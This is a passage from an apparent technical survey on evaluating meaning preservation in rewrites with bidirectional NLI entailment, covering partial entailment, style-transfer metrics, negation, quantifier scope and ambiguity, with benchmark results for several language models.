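A collection that follows the strict definition would be a fairer test. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja built one from existing NLI data. They took the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI that people had labelled as entailment, reversed them, and kept those that an NLI model also labelled as entailment in the new order. They checked 100 pairs from each setting by hand and counted a pair as correct only if the two sentences had exactly the same meaning. The table gives the results for their larger model.

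| Source | Rule for the reversed pair | Pairs kept | Correct in manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment is the most probable label | 16,300 | 79% |
| SNLI | Entailment probability of at least 0.90 | 4,539 | 92% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment is the most probable label | 43,992 | 86% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment probability of at least 0.90 | 27,119 | 95% |

The smaller model did worse on SNLI, where 67% of the pairs were correct under the first rule. With samples of 100, the margin of error is up to about nine percentage points, so small differences between settings mean little.

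The 79% is well below the model's result on the ordinary SNLI test set, where 92% of its entailment labels matched the human labels. About a third of the test pairs are entailments, but few remain so when reversed, because workers usually wrote hypotheses that were shorter and less specific than the premises. When true entailments are rare, mistakes make up a larger share of the pairs that the model accepts. Published accuracy on SNLI is therefore an unreliable guide to the backward direction of a two-way test.

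A higher threshold removed many of the errors, but the two sentences in each remaining pair were also more alike in wording and length. This is a problem for style transfer, because a thorough rewrite is more likely to fail than a light one even when both are faithful. The manual check covered only the pairs the model kept, so it does not measure how many true paraphrases were lost at each threshold.

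Nighojkar and Licato made the difference in wording part of the task. In their Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, crowd workers tried to write a sentence that meant the same as a given one but looked as different as possible. Each submission earned up to a dollar, according to the formula

reward = *m* / (1 + e^(5*b*))²

where *m* is 1 if an NLI model finds entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the score from BLEURT, a program that rates how similar two sentences are. A less similar sentence earned more, and a sentence that failed the two-way test earned nothing. Workers made 5,007 attempts at 1,631 sentences. The NLI model found mutual entailment in 64.6% of the attempts, and 53.1% were also different enough in wording to earn a reward.

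People wrote these sentences, but the collection's labels are the NLI model's verdicts, and Nighojkar and Licato report no separate human labels. The collection therefore can't measure how well the two-way test agrees with readers. The same limitation applies to their experiments with another model, which they trained to detect paraphrases, because its score on the collection measures how well it predicts the NLI model's verdicts. That score rose from 0.22 to 0.53 after training on similar pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

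The model correctly rejected some of the 35%, because some workers had changed the meaning. One, for example, turned "You're crying" into "I did not cry". The model also wrongly accepted some pairs. It treated "The insurance will start in two years" as equivalent to "Two years later, the insurance coverage would begin", although the first counts from now and the second from some other date. Workers could see what a sentence would earn before they submitted it, so they had a way to find sentences that the model wrongly accepted and a reason to look for them.

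### From short answers to rewritten paragraphs

An accuracy of 95% on short answers does not mean the test will catch 95% of faulty rewrites. Two answers to the same trivia question usually either agree or name different things, whereas a faulty rewrite of a paragraph usually keeps most of the content and changes a detail.

A test set might contain 300 pairs of answers, of which 150 have the same meaning, 135 are obviously different, and 15 differ only in a detail. A model that wrongly accepted all 15 close pairs and made no other mistakes would score 95%. If every faulty rewrite differed from its source only in a detail, the same model might catch none of them.

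Human labellers can also use the question to decide which differences matter. If the question is where someone studied, "Yale" and "Yale University" are the same answer. A paragraph being rewritten comes with no question, so any of its details might matter. People labelling short answers therefore accept some omissions that a person checking a rewrite would count as errors.

Length adds to the difficulty. Nighojkar and Licato limit their claims to single sentences, and Babakov and colleagues also worked with sentence pairs. *LongRecall* handles longer texts by first splitting them into facts, so its figures apply only when the splitting has gone well.

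Anyone who plans to use the test on paragraphs should measure its errors on paragraphs of the same kind. They should have people label a sample that includes both faithful rewrites and rewrites with a single changed detail, then report the error rate for each group separately. A modest sample gives only a rough estimate. If the test caught 90 of 100 faulty rewrites, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

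## Rewrites that add, drop or generalise content

One added or missing detail is enough to make a rewrite fail the two-way test, but people often still accept such a rewrite as a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which annotators judged paraphrase and entailment separately. Among the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, they found entailment in both directions for 64%, in one direction for 28% and in neither for 8%. A two-way test that made no mistakes would therefore reject 36% of these paraphrases. Whether it should reject them depends on what the rewrite is for.

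### Partial entailment

Partial entailment means that only one of two texts entails the other, or that a text entails some of the other's claims but not all. The table shows how different changes to the sentence "The dog barked at midnight" affect entailment in each direction.

| Change | Rewrite | Forward: source entails rewrite | Backward: rewrite entails source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The dog barked." | Holds | Fails |
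| More general word | "The animal barked at midnight." | Holds | Fails |
| Addition | "The old dog barked at midnight." | Fails | Holds |
| More specific word | "The terrier barked at midnight." | Fails | Holds |
| Replacement | "The dog barked at noon." | Fails | Fails |

Changing "dog" to "animal" works like an omission, because the reader can no longer tell what kind of animal it was. (Negation can reverse these effects: "no animal barked" is a stronger claim than "no dog barked".)

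Removing words can make a claim stronger. If a rewriter shortens "The software update could potentially fix the bug" to "The software update fixes the bug", the forward direction fails. The source sentence comes from *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking whether claims extracted from a text follow from it. Under its instructions, a claim may lose a date, place or instrument, but not an "if", an "unless" or a "might". This mostly agrees with the logic of the forward direction, since removing a date usually weakens a claim, while removing a condition strengthens it. Removing a place can either weaken or strengthen a claim. Without "in Germany", the sentence "Public universities in Germany offer tuition-free education" becomes a claim about public universities everywhere.

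### What a single verdict hides

Rewrite C omits only "in March" from the committee sentence, while rewrite F, "Roughly half the money came back in March", omits the committee's decision altogether. The forward direction holds and the backward direction fails for both, so the strict rule rejects both without showing that F's loss is much worse. Using the backward probability instead of the label does not help, because it estimates the chance that the rewrite supports the whole source, not how much of the source is missing. A perfect model would give both rewrites a probability near zero.

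This all-or-nothing standard dates from the first entailment competition, where annotators had to answer "false" if any part of the hypothesis could not be inferred from the text, according to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020). *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment* (2013) investigated partial entailment, then a recent idea, as a way to describe hypotheses that are "almost entailed". A shared task on automatically grading students' science answers, described in *Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity* (2016), expected a correct answer to entail the reference answer, but a pilot version also had participants label the reference answer's separate facets.

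In *PropSegmEnt*, Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues (2022) measured how common partial entailment is. They used pairs of news reports on the same event and pairs of Wikipedia articles on the same subject from different language editions. Annotators split each sentence into propositions, the separate facts a reader learns from it, and judged whether the other document entailed each one. In one example, a sentence places the Andy Warhol Museum in Warhol's hometown of Pittsburgh and adds that it has an extensive permanent collection. The other document supports only the proposition that Pittsburgh was his hometown, so the whole sentence would count as "neutral".

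The other document supported at least part of 46% of the sentences, but it only partly entailed 74% of those. A model that classifies whole sentences would therefore miss about three-quarters of the sentences with some support. These documents had different authors, so the figures do not predict how often a rewrite is partly entailed.

### Whether extra detail is an error

Researchers who use the two-way test to group answers to a question often complain that it rejects harmless detail. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested this on 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different length in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They sampled 20 answers to each question from a language model, kept those labelled correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. In their example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin." and the long one is a sentence saying that he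 wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859.

An NLI model gave the pairs a mean entailment probability of 0.29, averaged over both directions. An encoder that Hoche and colleagues had trained to compare answers to a given question gave the same pairs a mean similarity of 0.80. The encoder converts each answer, together with the question, into a vector. Hoche and colleagues trained it on sets of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question, moving the vectors of the correct answers closer together and the vector of the incorrect answer away from them. This training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, whatever else they contain.

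The gap between 0.29 and 0.80 is hard to interpret because one figure is a probability and the other is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Hoche and colleagues also tested the encoder on the kind of pair they had trained it to score highly, though with different questions. Better evidence for the encoder comes from detecting wrong answers, where it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons and raised the mean area under the ROC curve for semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73.

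Extra detail also cannot fully explain the NLI model's low score. Once the question is known, the longer answer in each pair should entail the shorter one. The overall mean was 0.29, so the average in that direction was at most 0.58, even if every probability in the other direction was 0. The model must therefore have missed many real entailments. Bare names may be part of the reason, since pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" averaged only 0.27, although the sentence adds almost nothing to the name once the question is known. Rewrites are normally full sentences, so they may score better.

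The definition would still be in dispute even if the model made no errors. Hoche and colleagues count the publication date as irrelevant because the question asks only who wrote the book. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument using two answers to a question about the capital of France. One answer is "Paris", and the other adds that Paris is a romantic city with more than 2,000 years of history. Both answer the question equally well, but only the longer one entails the shorter one.

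In a rewrite, the added date may be the error the user wants to find. If the source says only that Darwin wrote the book, a reader of the rewrite will assume that 1859 came from the source too. This date is right, but a rewriter that supplies dates from memory will sometimes get one wrong. The experiment with 1,000 pairs could have missed such mistakes. Its correctness labels came from comparing each answer with a short reference answer, so a long answer that named Darwin but gave the wrong year could still have counted as correct.

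Some rejections look like mistakes under either view. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) reports that an NLI model did not classify two descriptions of mammals as entailing each other. Both describe mammals as warm-blooded and hairy, but only one mentions humans and dogs as examples. Most readers know that humans and dogs are mammals, so they could infer each description from the other.

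### Longer answers in a military simulation

With longer texts, the test can reject almost every pair. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked language models to advise a president during a simulated crisis and wanted to measure how much repeated answers differed. In preliminary tests, they grouped the answers with the strict two-way rule and computed

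inconsistency = Σᵢ (*n* − |*C*ᵢ|) / (*n*² − *n*),

where *n* is the number of answers and |*C*ᵢ| is the size of the group that contains answer *i*. The result is 0 if all the answers are in one group and 1 if every answer is in a group of its own.

The scores were too high to show differences between models or between scenarios. Relaxing the rule to require entailment in only one direction and no contradiction did not help, because the NLI model labelled most pairs neutral in both directions. The answers were usually several sentences long, so each was likely to contain something the other lacked.

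Rewrite G, "Not all twelve grants were approved; after an audit, roughly half the money came back", omits the month given in the source and adds an audit, so the correct label is neutral in both directions. A rewrite on an unrelated subject would get the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues think their models rarely gave equivalent answers, so the entailment verdicts on those answers may have been correct but too coarse to be useful.

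They used BERTScore instead, which matches words in the two texts by the similarity of their embeddings. To check it, they made controlled changes to a separate set of answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average difference of 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping the structure produced 0.37. But when they appended one irrelevant sentence, the measured difference was smaller for longer texts. An invented sentence in a long rewrite could therefore have little effect on the score.

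### What looser rules give up

The simplest way to tolerate extra detail is to accept entailment in either direction. Kaur and colleagues take the larger of the two entailment probabilities, so "Paris" matches the longer answer about its history. Their method detected unreliable answers slightly better than Kuhn and colleagues' original grouping. It also compares each new answer with every member of a group, not just one, so the looser rule may not explain all of the improvement. Applied to rewrites, the rule would accept any addition or any omission, but not both together.

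If only one kind of change is acceptable, it is safer to choose the direction in advance. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) does this for sentences taken from fact-checking articles and rewritten to make sense on their own. These rewrites have to add context, such as the name behind a pronoun, so the method requires the rewrite to entail the source sentence but not the reverse. It averages the following score over all the rewrites:

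score = *E*(*p*, *s*) × (1 − *O*(*p*, *s*)),

where *E* measures how far the rewrite *p* entails the source sentence *s*, and *O* is the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the source. The second factor penalises rewrites that merely copy.

The formula also rewards additions even if they are false. Suppose a rewrite repeats all ten words of its source, adds ten new ones and fully entails the source. Its score is 1 × (1 − 10/20) = 0.5. Adding ten more words of invented content would raise the score to 1 − 10/30 = 0.67. A separate forward check, with the whole article as the premise, could detect the invented content while still allowing context from elsewhere in the article.

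A program could instead require only that neither text contradicts the other, but this would pass rewrites F and G as well as C. Contradiction made up only 0.2% of the annotators' labels in Chen and colleagues' data. They suggest that this is partly because it is hard to be sure that two documents refer to the same thing. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) uses entailment and contradiction in both directions, together with a similarity score, to decide whether to replace a colloquial claim from a conversation with a plainer version. If the plainer version fails, the program keeps the original. This is a sensible default for fact-checking, but someone who asked for a rewrite would not get one.

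Grewal and colleagues replace entailment with the average similarity between embeddings. With Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, their measure classed 78% of the right answers as trustworthy, compared with 65% for semantic entropy, but it also classed 26% of the wrong ones as trustworthy, compared with 17%. Texts can also score high despite a crucial difference. The two descriptions of mammals scored 0.93, but Hoche and colleagues found that pairs that differed only in the fact that answered the question, such as whether Darwin or Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*, averaged 0.91 with another general-purpose encoder.

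Comparing texts relative to a question avoids some of these problems, because the question determines which details count. But Hoche and colleagues' encoder kept most of its improvement without seeing the question. When they removed the question from both training and testing, the mean area under the ROC curve for their best method fell only from 0.759 to 0.742. The encoder had apparently learned from other answers which parts of a sentence usually matter.

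To apply this idea to a rewrite, the user would have to supply the questions. For the committee sentence, they might be whether the committee approved every grant and how much of the money came back. A reader can answer both from rewrite C, so it passes, but can't answer the first from rewrite F, so it fails. Rewrite G also passes, because neither question covers the audit it adds. Questions written from the source therefore catch omissions but often miss invented content.

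### Comparing claim by claim

Another approach is to split both texts into short facts and record what happened to each. *AtomEval* (2026) does this for rewrites intended to fool fact-checking programs. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers. A rewrite is valid if it preserves the main proposition under attack. Separate diagnostics record facts that the rewrite added or replaced, and important content, such as dates and quantities, that it deleted, weakened or generalised. These diagnostics do not affect whether the rewrite is valid, so a user can see that a date was lost without having to reject the rewrite.

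*FactEHR* (2024) provides a way to turn such comparisons into rates. It evaluates lists of facts that language models have extracted from clinical notes. Fact precision is the share of the extracted facts that the whole note entails, and fact recall is the share of the note's sentences that the whole list entails. For a rewrite, the corresponding rates are

kept = source claims that the whole rewrite entails ÷ all source claims

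unsupported = rewrite claims that the whole source does not entail ÷ all rewrite claims.

The committee sentence contains three claims: the committee did not approve all twelve grants, about half the money was returned, and money was returned in March. Rewrite H in the table is "Not all twelve grants were approved; roughly half the money came back in the first half of the year."

| Rewrite | Change | Claims kept | Claims unsupported |
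|---|---|---|---|
| C | Drops "in March" | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| F | Drops the committee's decision | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| G | Drops "in March" and adds an audit | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| H | Generalises "March" to "the first half of the year" | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The unsupported rate reveals the invention in rewrite G, which a single verdict could not distinguish from an omission. However, the kept rate is the same for all four rewrites, so it does not separate losing a date from losing a decision, or reflect that rewrite H narrows the date to six months.

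Weights can correct the first of these problems. If the user gives the decision a weight of 3, the amount 2 and the month 1, rewrite C keeps 5/6 of the weighted content and rewrite F keeps 3/6. The weights depend on a judgement about what matters to the reader, which an NLI model cannot supply. Listing the lost and unsupported claims also helps, because one serious error in a long text may barely change the rate.

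The rates also depend on how the texts are split. If a program treated "about half of the money was returned in March" as a single claim, rewrite C would keep 1 of 2 claims instead of 2 of 3. Chen and colleagues found that even trained annotators often split sentences differently. The F1 score between annotators' sets of propositions was only 0.57, where two propositions matched if they shared at least 80% of their combined words. Agreement on whether a document entailed a given proposition was much higher, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84. Comparisons between rewrites should therefore use a single list of claims from the source.

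### Changes that the requested style requires

Sometimes the user asks for a change of content, as in sentiment transfer. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) therefore rates such rewrites using a prompt with an instruction to ignore sentiment differences that result from the transfer.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, argue that any measure of content preservation should take the requested style into account. They built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each source, writing 100 by hand and generating the rest with GPT-4o-mini. In each pair, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped name, a missing fact or an invented detail. The requests included making a text more polite, persuasive,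 formal or positive.

Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content unrelated to the requested style. Their guidelines ruled out dropped, invented or confused facts "except where necessary to achieve the requested change". The table shows each automatic measure's Pearson correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. The middle column is an average over five older collections of rewrites by style-transfer systems.

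| Measure | Older collections | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| METEOR (shared words) | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (questions answered from both texts) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| BLEURT (trained similarity score) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Pauli and colleagues' likelihood score | 0.59 | 0.57 |
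| Llama 3, prompted with the requested style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the new test set, the correlations for METEOR and cosine similarity did not differ significantly from zero, and BLEU's was negative. Pauli and colleagues suggest that similarity measures looked better than they were on the older collections because rewrites that kept the content also tended to keep the wording. The new set was built to break that link by placing the errors in the rewrites that look most like their sources. The results show a real weakness in these measures, but not how often they would fail on ordinary rewrites.

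None of the measures was a two-way entailment score. BERTScore used a model trained on MultiNLI, but only to produce word embeddings, not to label entailment. The study therefore doesn't show how well the two-way test would have agreed with the raters.

One of its examples suggests that the strict rule would have had trouble telling a rewrite that keeps the source's event from one that changes it. The task is to make a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president more positive. One rewrite has the two "great" presidents strengthening important ties over lunch. The other has the Chinese president enjoying lunch with the Brazilian first lady. The source does not support "strengthen important ties" or "enjoys", so the forward direction fails for both rewrites and the strict rule rejects both. The backward direction separates them, because only the first rewrite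 still entails that the two presidents had lunch.

Pauli and colleagues' likelihood score builds the requested style into the calculation. A language model estimates the probability of each word (or part of a word) in the rewrite under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log max(*p*ᵢ style, *p*ᵢ paraphrase, *p*ᵢ repeat),

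where *n* is the number of words or word parts. A word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions, so an expected change of style costs little and an invented name costs a lot. An omission may be harder to detect, because a missing word has no probability to include in the sum. The score also failed on sentiment, where its correlation with the ratings was not significantly different from zero.

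The two-way test can account for style if it works claim by claim. The user states which differences the requested style allows, and the program excludes them before calculating the two rates. For example, a simpler version of a medical text may have to replace "osteoarthritis" with "a joint disease", which makes backward entailment fail. It may also have to explain other terms, which can make forward entailment fail. A politer version may turn "Your invoice is late" into "Your invoice seems to be late", but this weakens the claim unnecessarily, since "I'm sorry to say that your invoice is late" is also polite.

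A broad exemption for changes of style would defeat the purpose of the check, because a judge might then accept a benefit that the rewriter invented to make an advertisement more persuasive. Pauli and colleagues' guidelines set a stricter standard, that a change must be necessary. In a more positive version of the committee sentence, that standard would rule out "The committee approved most of the twelve grants", because the source does not support the claim and a positive tone does not require it. The rewriter could instead write that about half of the money was not returned, which is more encouraging and follows from the source.

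## Negation and the scope of quantifiers

Deleting words usually weakens a claim, but negation can reverse this effect. "A small dog barked" entails "A dog barked", whereas "No dog barked" entails "No small dog barked". Suppose a rewriter shortens "The committee approved no grants for travel abroad" to "The committee approved no grants for travel". The rewrite also rules out grants for domestic travel, which the source does not. The rewrite therefore entails the source, but the source does not entail the rewrite, which is the pattern an addition normally produces. A program that treats every deletion as harmless would miss the new claim.

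### Upward and downward contexts

The reversal comes from the meaning of quantifiers, words such as "a", "no", "every" and "most". *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) follows a long tradition in logic by treating a quantifier as a relation between two sets. Let *D* be the set of dogs, *S* the set of small dogs and *B* the set of things that barked. "A dog barked" is true when *D* ∩ *B*, the set of dogs that barked, has at least one member, and "No dog barked" is true when it is empty. Every small dog is a dog, so *S* ∩ *B* lies inside *D* ∩ *B*. If the smaller set has a member, so does the larger one, which is why "A small dog barked" entails "A dog barked". If the larger set is empty, so is the smaller one, which is why "No dog barked" entails "No small dog barked".

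A position in a sentence is an upward context if replacing the term there with a more general one never makes a true sentence false. It is a downward context if replacing the term with a more specific one never does. The table applies these definitions to sentences of the form "[quantifier] *A* is a *B*".

| Quantifier | True when | Position of *A* | Position of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a", "some" | At least one *A* is a *B* | Upward | Upward |
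| "no" | No *A* is a *B* | Downward | Downward |
| "every" | All *A*s are *B*s | Downward | Upward |
| "not every" | At least one *A* is not a *B* | Upward | Downward |
| "most" | More *A*s are *B*s than are not | Neither | Upward |

Deleting a modifier such as "small" makes a term more general, so it weakens the claim in an upward context and strengthens it in a downward one. Deleting it after "most" does neither, because most small dogs could have barked while most dogs stayed silent, and the reverse is also possible. Words other than quantifiers, such as "without", also create downward contexts, so "She left without a coat" entails "She left without a warm coat".

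Natural logic uses these contexts to draw inferences directly from sentences. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, summarise the version that MacCartney and Manning developed in 2007 and 2009. It breaks the difference between two sentences into small edits, assigns a relation to each edit, adjusts that relation for the context, and combines the results. Here is how it would treat a rewriter who shortens "Every small dog barked at midnight" to "Every dog barked":

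| Edit | Context | Effect on the claim | Direction that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small dog" becomes "dog" | Downward | Stronger | Backward |
| "barked at midnight" becomes "barked" | Upward | Weaker | Forward |

The first edit breaks the forward direction and the second breaks the backward direction, so the whole rewrite should be labelled neutral both ways, even though the rewriter only deleted words. The large dogs may have been silent, and the small ones may have barked at noon. If the sentence had begun with "No" instead of "Every", both edits would have strengthened the claim and the backward direction would have held.

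A second negation restores the original direction. "It is not true that no small dog barked" entails "It is not true that no dog barked". A program therefore has to work out which operators apply to each term, and in what order, because a negative word alone does not establish a downward context.

### One source, two readings

The order of operators can be ambiguous. This is why "did not approve all twelve grants" can mean either "not all" or "none", depending on whether "not" applies to "all" or the reverse. If *G*(*x*) means that *x* is one of the twelve grants and *A*(*x*) means that the committee approved *x*, the two readings are

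not all: ¬∀*x* (*G*(*x*) → *A*(*x*))

none: ∀*x* (*G*(*x*) → ¬*A*(*x*)),

where ∀*x* means "for every *x*". The choice of reading reverses the verdicts on rewrite A, which begins "Not all twelve grants were approved", and rewrite B, which begins "None of the twelve grants was approved".

| Reading of the source | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Not all | Both directions hold | Forward fails |
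| None | Backward fails | Both directions hold |

A test that returns one label per direction does not show which reading of the source the model used. If a model labels the forward direction of rewrite B as entailment, it may have taken the source to mean "none", or it may have taken it to mean "not all" and made a mistake. The model may also use different readings in the two runs. For example, the "none" reading entails the rewrite "The committee approved fewer than half of the twelve grants", and this rewrite entails the "not all" reading. A model that used "none" in the forward run and "not all" in the backward run would therefore return entailment twice, although the rewrite matches neither reading.

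*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 premise–hypothesis pairs for studying ambiguity. A language model generated most of the pairs, and linguistics students labelled them. Annotators could give a pair several labels, and they wrote a clarified version of the sentence for each label. About 35% of the pairs were ambiguous, and the researchers estimated that 7.6% of these ambiguities concerned scope.

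In one AmbiEnt example, the premise is that many schools have banned a novel, and the hypothesis is "The novel has not been banned in many schools." The hypothesis could mean that many schools have not banned the novel, which is neutral, or that not many schools have banned it, which is a contradiction. When nine crowd workers had to pick a single label, four picked neutral and five picked contradiction. When they were shown a clarified version of each reading, all nine agreed on both labels. Across the ambiguous pairs that workers reviewed, agreement (Fleiss's kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after clarification, so much of the apparent disagreement between people came from ambiguity in the sentences.

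Models did much worse at separating readings. The best NLI model that Liu and colleagues trained to return a set of labels got the whole set right for 43.6% of pairs. GPT-4 produced acceptable clarifications for 32% of a sample, while about 90% of the dataset's own clarifications were acceptable. GPT-4 was also inconsistent. For 76% of pairs of readings, it accepted that a sentence might mean either one, but also accepted, for each reading, that the sentence could mean only that. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

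### What to do with an ambiguous source

A program that checks rewrites needs a policy for ambiguous sources, such as keeping the ambiguity, keeping the most likely reading, or rejecting the source until its author clarifies it.

To keep the ambiguity, a rewrite must allow the same readings as the source, as "The committee didn't approve all of the twelve grants" does. A program checking this would have to list the readings of both texts and match every reading in each list to an equivalent in the other. This policy suits a contract whose parties may later dispute the wording, because the rewriter has no authority to decide which reading is correct. It is a poor fit for plain-language rewriting, because readers usually want to know what happened and few rewordings keep exactly the same ambiguity.

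Keeping the most likely reading fits the reader-based definition of textual entailment. For the committee sentence, this policy accepts A and rejects B. It might accept B and reject A if the next sentence in the document were "All twelve applicants had gone elsewhere for money." The program therefore needs the surrounding text, and it will sometimes choose the wrong reading.

How serious a wrong guess is depends on how the readings are related. Rewrite A is true on either reading and at worst leaves something out, but rewrite B is false if the committee approved even one grant. When one reading entails the other, it is safer to keep the weaker one. A program could enforce this by requiring the source to entail the rewrite on every plausible reading, and the rewrite to entail the source only on the most likely one.

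Rejecting ambiguous sources works only if a program can find the ambiguities that matter, but a formal grammar finds far too many. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 5% of the sentences in one parsed collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses each when every order of the quantifiers was counted.

They also tried a more selective method, based on the fact that a paraphrase must either preserve an ambiguity or settle on one reading. They generated five paraphrases of each of 200 political claims and flagged a claim if their model gave any paraphrase more than one label. The method flagged 88.8% of the claims whose published fact-checks described an ambiguity, but only 12.4% of the flagged claims were in that group. Some of the rest contained real ambiguities that the fact-checkers had not mentioned. An author might accept this many queries about a contract, but probably not about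 a newsletter.

For most rewriting, keeping the likeliest reading seems the best default, with the weaker reading preferred when the context does not decide.

### How well models handle negation

Several older test sets focus on negation. MoNLI combines it with entailment between individual words, NaN-NLI covers negation of only part of a clause, and ScoNe tests whether models can reason about negation after further training or with examples in the prompt. According to Doan and colleagues, such tests showed that neural NLI models often fail to generalize to new words, scopes and forms of negation. They also cite Hossain and colleagues' 2020 analysis, among others, as finding that standard NLI benchmarks contain little negation. A model can therefore score well on SNLI or MultiNLI without handling negation reliably.

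Making language models larger was not enough to solve their problems with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews earlier work in which larger models did no better or even worse on negation until developers trained them to follow instructions. It also cites a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, on which further training improved models' handling of negation but did not fully fix it. In Elkins and Chun's 2026 audit of ethical decisions, open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

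In the benchmark's own experiments, accuracy changed greatly when the same negation appeared as a prefix instead of the word "not", although the content was identical. Rewriters often make this change, as when "not finished" becomes "unfinished". A judge that is sensitive to the form of a negation may reject a faithful rewrite just because that form changed.

Doan and colleagues tested seven open-weight language models. Each prompt gave one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to decide whether the claim must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could not be determined (neutral). The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, only one of three statements concerned the same event as the claim.

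| Model | Same event, either sentence may be negated | Different events (correct answer: cannot be determined) | One relevant statement among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

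Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to nearly everything, so they scored 50% only because half the claims were true. As judges in a two-way test, they would pass almost any rewrite. These are small models, and Doan and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently. Still, a prompted judge needs testing on negation before anyone relies on it, since models of similar size ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance.

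Doan and colleagues also investigated how the better models reach their answers. They proposed a rule with two parts. Let *m* be 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The rule computes

*r* = *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂

and answers "true" if *r* is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" if it is 0. Two negated sentences about the same event agree, because −1 × −1 = 1.

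To test whether models use something like this rule, Doan and colleagues replaced part of the internal state a model had computed for one prompt with the corresponding part from another prompt, then checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In the strictest version, the original prompt concerned different events, so its answer was "cannot be determined". For Qwen3-8B, replacing both the part linked to matching events and the part linked to agreement between negations gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 98.5% and 92.3% of cases, while replacing only one part worked in at most 2.8%. For Phi-4 Mini, replacing both worked in 92.3% and 62.8% of cases, and replacing only one in at most 12.5%. The two parts evidently interact, though Doan and colleagues do not claim that the models literally multiply them.

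This evidence covers a narrow kind of negation. The rule gives the same answer when the two sentences are swapped, because neither *m* nor the product depends on their order. If a model used only this rule, the second run of a two-way test would be redundant. Differences between the two directions come from containment, as between "small dog" and "dog", which the experiment excluded by using proper names. Doan and colleagues also acknowledge that, given "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", their rule finds no matching event and returns "cannot be determined", although the claim is false.

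Their test on MultiNLI sentences comes closer to checking a rewrite. They used 155 groups of four pairs, made by negating the premise *P*, the hypothesis *H*, both or neither. In each group, the premise entailed the hypothesis when both sentences or neither were negated, but not when only one was. If each negation applies to its whole sentence, such a group tests entailment in both directions. "Not *P*" entails "not *H*" exactly when *H* entails *P*, so the pair with two negations checks the backward direction of the original pair.

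Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% of the individual pairs correctly but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. If the errors had been independent, about 41% and 9% of the groups would have been fully correct, so the errors tended to fall in the same groups. Qwen3-8B had been almost perfect on the artificial sentences, so scores from simple templates are not a reliable guide to performance on pairs like these.

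### How well models handle quantifiers

Cui and colleagues found quantifiers in about 10% of the hypotheses in standard NLI test sets. They trained two neural models, BERT and RoBERTa, on several NLI collections, and both were slightly less accurate on hypotheses with quantifiers than overall. BERT scored 83.3% on these hypotheses and 84.4% overall, while RoBERTa scored 85.5% and 87.3%. BERT scored 83% on "some" and "all" but only 74% on "most" and "few", which compare the sizes of two sets.

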